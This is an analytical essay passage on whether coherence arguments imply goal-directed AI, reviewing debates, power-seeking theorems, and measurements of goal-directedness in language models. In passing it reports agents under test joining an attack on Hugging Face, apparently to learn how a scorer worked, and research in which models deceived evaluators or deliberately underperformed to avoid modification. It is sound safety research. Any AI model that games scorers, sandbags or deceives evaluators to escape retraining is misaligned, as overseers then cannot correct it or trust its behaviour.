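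Ngo's objection has little force against a program that stores its utilities, like the one that stores Ana's, but more against systems whose preferences nobody wrote down, because we can't say what we would be looking for.

Shah replied that the step that interested Grace works if the agent already cares about something fairly simple. He still objected to inferring that a system has goals because it is intelligent. For instance, he doubted that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, cares about things, or that an extremely capable expert system would.

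Grace then distinguished weak goals from strong ones. An agent has weak goals if it is sometimes driven toward something, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She and Shah agreed that coherence might push an agent from weak goals toward strong ones, but that it does not give goals to an agent that has none. Another commenter thought a single scale from weak to strong was too simple, because people and animals pursue several goals that they cannot all maximize, and often settle for a mixture.

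The pressure Grace describes also doesn't make an agent care about outcomes in particular. Her example is a creature that has always valued red balls at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. Its preferences are consistent, so it faces no obvious pressure from within to change, but its makers may want to change it. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your program buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have done better together.

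A different argument is that preferences about outcomes are more likely to survive when an AI modifies or replaces itself. *Foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard* attributes to Yudkowsky and others the view that superintelligent AI will by default behave like a pure consequentialist, which cares only about outcomes. A commenter doubted that Yudkowsky had ever said this, but gave a reason to expect something close to it. An AI that doesn't want to commit murder itself might still build a successor that is willing to, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive will want its successor to want the same. A preference about one's own actions therefore needs some extra mechanism to persist in the same way.

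This is plausible, but only for systems that build successors, and it applies to more than preferences about final outcomes. A system that wants the world to have some property at all times also has a reason to build successors that want the same thing.

### Would most goals lead to the same behavior?

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues, including Shah, proved roughly that for most ways of assigning rewards to states, the best policy keeps the agent's options open. This theorem seems to let us predict an agent's behavior without knowing its goal.

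Suppose a system can either let someone switch it off or enter a room with three doors. Being off is permanent, and so is whatever lies behind each door, so there are four final states. If only the final state matters, we can assign any four different numbers to these states as rewards in 24 ways. In 18 of them the highest number is behind a door, so the system should enter the room. Turner and colleagues proved similar results for more complicated environments in which the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other.

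The proportion depends on how we count outcomes. If there were five different off states and the system could choose among them, one of them would have the highest reward in five cases out of eight, so the best policy for most reward functions would be to allow the shutdown.

The effect can disappear if rewards depend on histories. Suppose the system presses one of two buttons three times, and pressing Left first seals it in a box, so that its later presses change nothing outside the box. Four of the eight possible sequences begin with Left and four with Right. If we assign eight different numbers to the sequences at random, the highest is equally likely to fall on a sequence that begins with Left or one that begins with Right. A system with a randomly chosen utility function over histories therefore has no tendency to stay out of the box.

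"Most" also depends on treating all the ways of distributing the rewards as equally likely. In six of the 24 ways, the system should let itself be switched off, and developers who wanted such a system would not choose at random. Even if we know which rewards they chose, the trained system may not be aiming at them.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares also tried to formalize the idea that agents with different goals will want resources. According to a commenter under Shah's post, their key assumption is that additional resources would let the agent use a strategy with strictly higher utility. The twitching robot doesn't satisfy this assumption, since its current twitching already achieves the highest possible total under its utility function.

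The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow later asked what instrumental rationality implies if an agent's desires are selected at random. He found that such agents tend to leave less to chance, keep their present desires and favor choices that give them more options later. He did not find that they similarly tend to acquire resources or improve themselves, and concluded that his results give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

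The philosopher Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he argued that it may not help us predict much, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what the agent wants. For example, the key to a workshop gives more power to someone who wants to build a boat, while the key to an archive gives more to someone who wants to write a history. Tarsney thought the claim would be more useful for predicting an agent with a good chance of gaining almost complete power, since that much power would help with either goal.

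### The exchange of 2026

Yudkowsky commented on Shah's post in 2026, more than seven years after it appeared. He wrote that the post seemed to completely miss how the argument works, and asked whether he was overlooking something.

He started from the example of an agent that pays to trade fruit in a circle. He said that if we train an AI by reinforcement learning in almost any environment that grades later outcomes, strategies that go around in circles will get worse grades. Something similar happens to living things, which is why animals mostly behave as if they have ranked desires. Training would remove even an infinitely strong preference for histories that contain circular trades, though one can imagine an agent that has it.

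Yudkowsky mentioned an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which agents under test at OpenAI carried out in July. He thought agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to succeed. METR (August 2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. The attack is good evidence that trained systems can pursue a result through many steps. It is weaker evidence that they care about nothing else, and the people running the test had not intended the result the agents pursued.

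One commenter answered that we first need a reason to think that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and can then argue that a highly competent agent will seek resources, resist being switched off and so on. Shah's point was that we cannot skip the first step, because an agent could be perfectly competent at satisfying a desire to avoid all planning and act at random. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky's remarks about training validly supplied the missing reason, especially since developers now train models by having a computer check whether their final answers are correct. The commenter also expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thought that because this is unproven, the possibility that it won't could matter for making such systems safe.

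Much of the rest of the exchange was about wording. Some participants thought the title of Shah's post was false and had misled many people. One of them said "coherence arguments" is the best available name for a wide range of arguments, including the one Yudkowsky had just made. The commenter who had divided the argument into two parts replied that the name has always referred to the claim that agents good at steering toward outcomes will act like utility maximizers. A claim about how developers will train AI is a different kind of claim.

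In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky usually specifies what the people in his examples want. In his hospital example, he states that Robert cares only about saving as many lives as possible, and does not try to derive that goal from coherence. But Shah reported that readers came away thinking that coherence theorems imply goal-directed agents, and he wrote his post to correct that impression. In a later review of the post, he said he had never claimed the arguments for AI risk were wrong, only that they rest on intuitions rather than provable theorems.

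The same commenter illustrated the missing premise with a class of unruly high school students who play at trading stocks. They don't care how much pretend money they end up with, and they enjoy making prices match numbers they find funny, such as 69 or 666, so the market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Someone objected that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who trade coherently. That is true only if some players want money. If none do, the pranks will continue until class ends.

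### What training adds

An AI in training differs from the students because somebody else decides what counts as doing well. A money pump gives an agent that likes going in circles no reason to change, but its grade in training does not depend on what it likes. Suppose trainers grade a trip-booking program by where the client ends up and how much money she has left. If it sends her from San Francisco through San Jose and Berkeley and back again, it gets a lower grade than a program that left her at home, and training will change it, whatever it may have preferred.

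But training removes only behavior that lowers the grade. If the trainers graded the program by the miles it traveled, the round trip would score higher than staying at home, and the program would learn to go in circles. Trainers can also grade the steps a system takes toward a result, as the reward function that Leike and colleagues described would.

A preference can also survive training if it doesn't hurt performance there. The booking program might avoid a certain airline whenever another offers the same fare, or it might send clients in circles only on a kind of trip that never came up in training. Yudkowsky's argument works less well against such weak or local preferences than against ones strong enough to interfere with the task everywhere, the clearest case being the infinitely strong preference he describes.

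High grades are also consistent with more than one utility function. One program's utility might depend on its clients arriving with money left over, and another's on its grades. The programs will behave alike as long as good trips earn good grades, and differently once somebody finds a way to change the grades directly.

For coherence to predict anything about an AI system, we have to assume that the system cares mostly about fairly coarse features of outcomes, that it isn't indifferent to most of them, and that its beliefs are reasonable. This is a claim about the system's ends, but unlike the kind of claim Korsgaard wanted, we don't have to show that reason requires those ends. It could be false of a particular system, so it isn't just a decision about how to describe outcomes. How developers train the system is our best evidence for it, and that evidence will be stronger for some systems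 than for others.

It also matters which outcomes the system cares about, and when those outcomes happen. An example in the discussion under *Foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard* compares two superintelligent systems. One wants its user to have power in the distant future, so its best plan might be to lock him up somewhere safe, take as much power as it can and hand it over later. The other wants him to have power continuously, so it can't lock him up even for a week.

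## If any behavior fits some goal, how can anyone test whether an AI system has goals?

How developers train an AI system gives us some evidence about its goals, but we would also like to check by examining the system. An obvious way is to infer its goals from its behavior. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from behavior and searching for rewards that would explain it.

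In an early paper on the problem, published in 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found that many reward functions, including a constant one, make the same behavior optimal. More observation removes some of the ambiguity. If we could watch an agent behave optimally in every possible environment, we could work out its rewards except for the choice of zero and unit. But this method assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, so we could never use it to show that the student who neglected her exam had failed at anything.

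### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They described an agent by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns reward functions into policies and represents all of the agent's skills and biases. A perfect planner turns any reward function into the best policy for it, while a hasty one produces a worse policy for many of them. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

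For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy is enough to prove this. So behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose we know only that the student went out on the night before her exam. Here are five explanations:

| Her rewards | Her planner | How well she did |
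|---|---|---|
| 1 for passing tomorrow, 0.4 for going out tonight | Counts tomorrow's rewards at a quarter of their value, then picks the highest | Badly, because passing was worth more |
| 0 for everything | Goes out whatever the rewards are | Neither well nor badly |
| 1 for going out, 0 for studying | Picks the highest immediate reward | As well as possible |
| −1 for going out, 0 for studying | Picks the lowest immediate reward | As badly as possible |
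| −1 for passing tomorrow, −0.4 for going out tonight | Counts tomorrow's rewards at a quarter of their value, then picks the lowest | Well, but by accident |

Under the first explanation, passing counts for only 0.25 that evening, so going out looks better to her. Under the last, she is trying to get the worst result but misjudges which one it is.

Most of us would choose the first explanation, but Korsgaard's instrumentalist has to choose the third, because he works out what she wanted by assuming that she planned well. Watching her on more evenings would not settle the matter, because we could extend each explanation to fit what we saw. Asking her would not settle it on its own, because her answer is also behavior, and a planner could make someone who dreads passing say "I want to pass." We usually assume that people say what they think, which is an assumption about their planners.

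Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Together these determine a policy, so a program that describes them needs only a little more code to describe the policy. Given the policy, it takes only a little more code to write "1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else." The second, third and fourth explanations are therefore always close to the simplest available. The fifth is the first with its signs reversed, which also takes very little code, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a student who wants to pass from one who dreads it.

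The explanation we would accept is probably more complicated than these, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include facts like that. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of their case with qualitative arguments, not a proof.

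They concluded that we need what they call normative assumptions, which we cannot learn by observing behavior. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. But in 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about what it was rational to do in Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

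The word "normative" fits some of these assumptions better than others. We have to make a normative judgment about what counts as planning well, but the assumption that people rarely seek the worst result is a factual claim, and we can make it without judging anyone's ends.

### Is a goal the best way to predict the system?

We could first ask whether it is worth attributing a goal to a system at all. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior does so by treating it as an expected utility maximizer. The best way to predict a chess program's next move is usually to imagine trying to win, rather than to work through its code by hand. For the twitching robot, we could write a short program that prints "twitch" over and over, or one that models the whole world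 and picks whatever maximizes a utility function that favors exactly what the twitches cause. The second program would be longer and predict no better, so the robot would not count as goal-directed.

The robot fails this criterion, so the criterion rules something out. But the student's third explanation suggests that the robot fails by less than Fernandez supposed. A program can treat the robot as a maximizer without modeling the world, by assigning 1 to twitching now and 0 to everything else and then picking the action with the higher number. That takes perhaps a line or two more than printing "twitch." Fernandez accepted that the choice of programming language can shift these comparisons by a fixed amount, which could easily be more than two lines. The criterion works better when the goal has to be about something beyond the system's own actions, such as winning a game.

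Shah replied that the proposal proves too much. Many people without technical training do best by thinking of their laptops as pursuing goals, yet they need not worry that their laptops will take over the world. This objection applies mainly to Fernandez's looser version, in which the best model depends on what the person making the prediction knows. Another commenter objected that we would have to work out how a planned AI system will behave to find out whether it is best modeled as a maximizer, and by then we could already see whether it is going to deceive us.

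Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) developed a version of the idea that yields probabilities, which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They compared the hypothesis that a system is an agent, which pursues some utility function and occasionally acts at random, with the hypothesis that it is just a device. They gave simpler utility functions a higher starting probability, then updated on what the system did. Their method assumes that an agent errs only at random, which is the kind of assumption about its planner that Armstrong and Mindermann said we cannot avoid.

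MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues one of a chosen set of utility functions, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward the cheese. It would be 0.69 if the mouse always went toward the cheese and 0 if it moved at random.

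A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19. The measure reflects how strongly the cheese influences where the mouse goes, whether the mouse seeks it or avoids it.

MacDermott and colleagues noticed that the measure becomes vacuous if a utility function may depend on the system's own actions, because every policy that never randomizes then gets the highest possible score. They therefore thought there would be little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces. If we look only at whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions, which favor getting it, favor missing it or are indifferent, and a mouse can score badly on all of them. But the mouse may be pursuing something we didn't include, so a low score does not show that it has no goal.

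A high score can mislead us too. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a corner of a 40-square grid while avoiding a cliff, and wind sometimes blew it off course. When MacDermott and colleagues extended the target from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score for the true reward fell, because reaching the target had become easier and was weaker evidence of trying. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path well. The measure correctly indicated that the agent was directed at something, but the best-fitting goal was narrower than the one for which the policy was optimal.

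### Asking language models what they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the preferences of large language models fit a utility function. They put together 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property." They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked them to choose one, allowing only the answers "A" and "B." They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

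From these answers they estimated an average utility for each outcome and how much that utility varies from one answer to the next. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and the difference between their utilities has a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this picture better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle. If a model, or Maurice, answered at random, a quarter of the triples would form circles. Larger models also valued a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, at closer to the average of the values they placed on its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

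The models could have failed this test because Mazeika and colleagues decided what counted as the same outcome. They treated receiving a parrot as one outcome, whatever the alternative was. If they had treated it as a different outcome for each alternative, as we did with Maurice's staying at home, no set of answers could have been circular.

It is less clear that the test measures what the models value. Someone who has memorized a restaurant guide can rank restaurants consistently without wanting to eat at any of them. A model that had learned how people tend to rank such outcomes might likewise give orderly answers without pursuing any of the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues reject the view that the models merely parrot their training data, because the preferences form a coherent whole. But they also found that the models' utilities become more alike as the models grow, and they suggest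 that overlapping training data is the reason. Models that imitated the orderly rankings in their training data would show both the coherence and the growing similarity.

The researchers' measure of completeness is also flawed because it treated a model's preferences as more complete the more confidently it chose, even though the model had to choose something. Thornley's collector, who has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, would also pick one if she had to. Her answers would reveal the gap only if the researchers also asked her to choose between the album and the egg plus a dollar.

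The most widely applicable objection is about which answers count as mistakes. From GPT-4o's choices between pairs, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the same model may deny this preference when asked directly. They treat the denial as misleading, but it could instead reflect the model's values, and the choices could be errors caused by an odd style of question. Their statistical method assumes that errors are random, so it counts any systematic bias as part of what the model values.

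### Effort and ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a paper that Shah co-wrote, avoid the question of what a model wants by giving it a goal. They ask how fully it uses its abilities to pursue that goal:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's abilities should allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. The model achieves 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as those abilities allow.

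Everitt and colleagues estimated the abilities by splitting each task into parts and testing the parts separately. The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks. They could measure a block's height any number of times, but each measurement contained a random error. The researchers ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind 30 times on each task.

Most of the models did not use their abilities fully, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took far fewer measurements when estimating heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then went ahead with the ones it had. It had the goal and had identified an available means to it, but did not take that means.

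This case closely parallels the student's, and the same excuse could apply. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring may be serving another aim. Their score measures only effort toward the goal in the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell far short of what its abilities allowed.

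The result also depends on assuming that the models do their best on the parts. If a model is careless when it only has to estimate heights, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overstate its goal-directedness. Still, the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which would be surprising if the scores measured only the quirks of individual tasks. The scores may not describe the much more capable models released since.

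### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a system pursues the wrong goal, its errors should be more consistent than if it pursues no particular goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask which kind of failure to expect from more capable systems. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into bias (how far its average result is from the correct one) and variance (how much its results differ from one another). They called variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence," which is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake.

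One of their tests used a benchmark of real programming problems, in which an AI agent's code has to pass a set of automatic checks. For a single check, their definitions give these numbers:

| How often the code passes | Total error | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

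The agent that passes nine times in ten makes the fewest mistakes but has the highest error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues recognize that a model can improve while becoming more incoherent in their sense, so a higher error-incoherence score need not mean more erratic behavior.

They found that models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Because harder questions might lead to longer reasoning, they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about equally accurate but much more incoherent, so the pattern in the table cannot explain this result.

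The evidence about model size is more mixed. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, as if they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the variance, but a system acting in the world usually cannot undo its actions and try again.

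Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But their method measures errors against the answers that each benchmark's makers chose as correct. Suppose a model's real aim is to finish within a minute, and it gives a different hasty answer each time. The method would count its errors as incoherent, even though its behavior is perfectly coherent with its aim. Open-ended safety questions have no correct answer to measure against, so for these Hägele and colleagues could report only how much the answers varied.

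They also chose tasks on which they believed the training objective matched what people intended. Where the two differ, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. The attack on Hugging Face looks more like that case, since nobody running the test intended the result the agents pursued.

### Looking inside

Shah thought that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed. In a traditional chess program, an engineer can find the code that scores positions and see that the program uses those scores to choose moves. Nobody writes such a function into a language model, so researchers have to look for one.

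Mazeika and colleagues trained probes, which are simple formulas, to predict the utility of each outcome from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes accounted for the choices almost as well as the utilities that the researchers had estimated directly from the answers. This is evidence that the models' activity contains information about how they rank outcomes, but it does not show that the models use that information to choose. One could test this by changing the activity that the probes detect and seeing whether the choices change to match.

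Mazeika and colleagues changed one model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that the change carried over to new scenarios. This is some evidence that the preferences belong to a general pattern and are not separate answers to separate questions, but it comes only from the model's answers.

MacDermott and colleagues expected that reverse-engineering a network might eventually reveal which outcomes it pursues, with findings that hold up when circumstances change, but in 2024 they considered such methods to be in their infancy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to develop them: good behavior becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable. A system with unwanted goals may behave helpfully because doing so serves those goals, and the paper cites research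 in which models deceived evaluators or deliberately performed badly, arguably to avoid modification.

Two systems could therefore do equally well on every test in this section, one because it aims to help and the other because it aims to avoid retraining. To tell them apart by their behavior, an evaluator would need a situation in which the two aims lead to different actions and the second system doesn't recognize that it is being tested.
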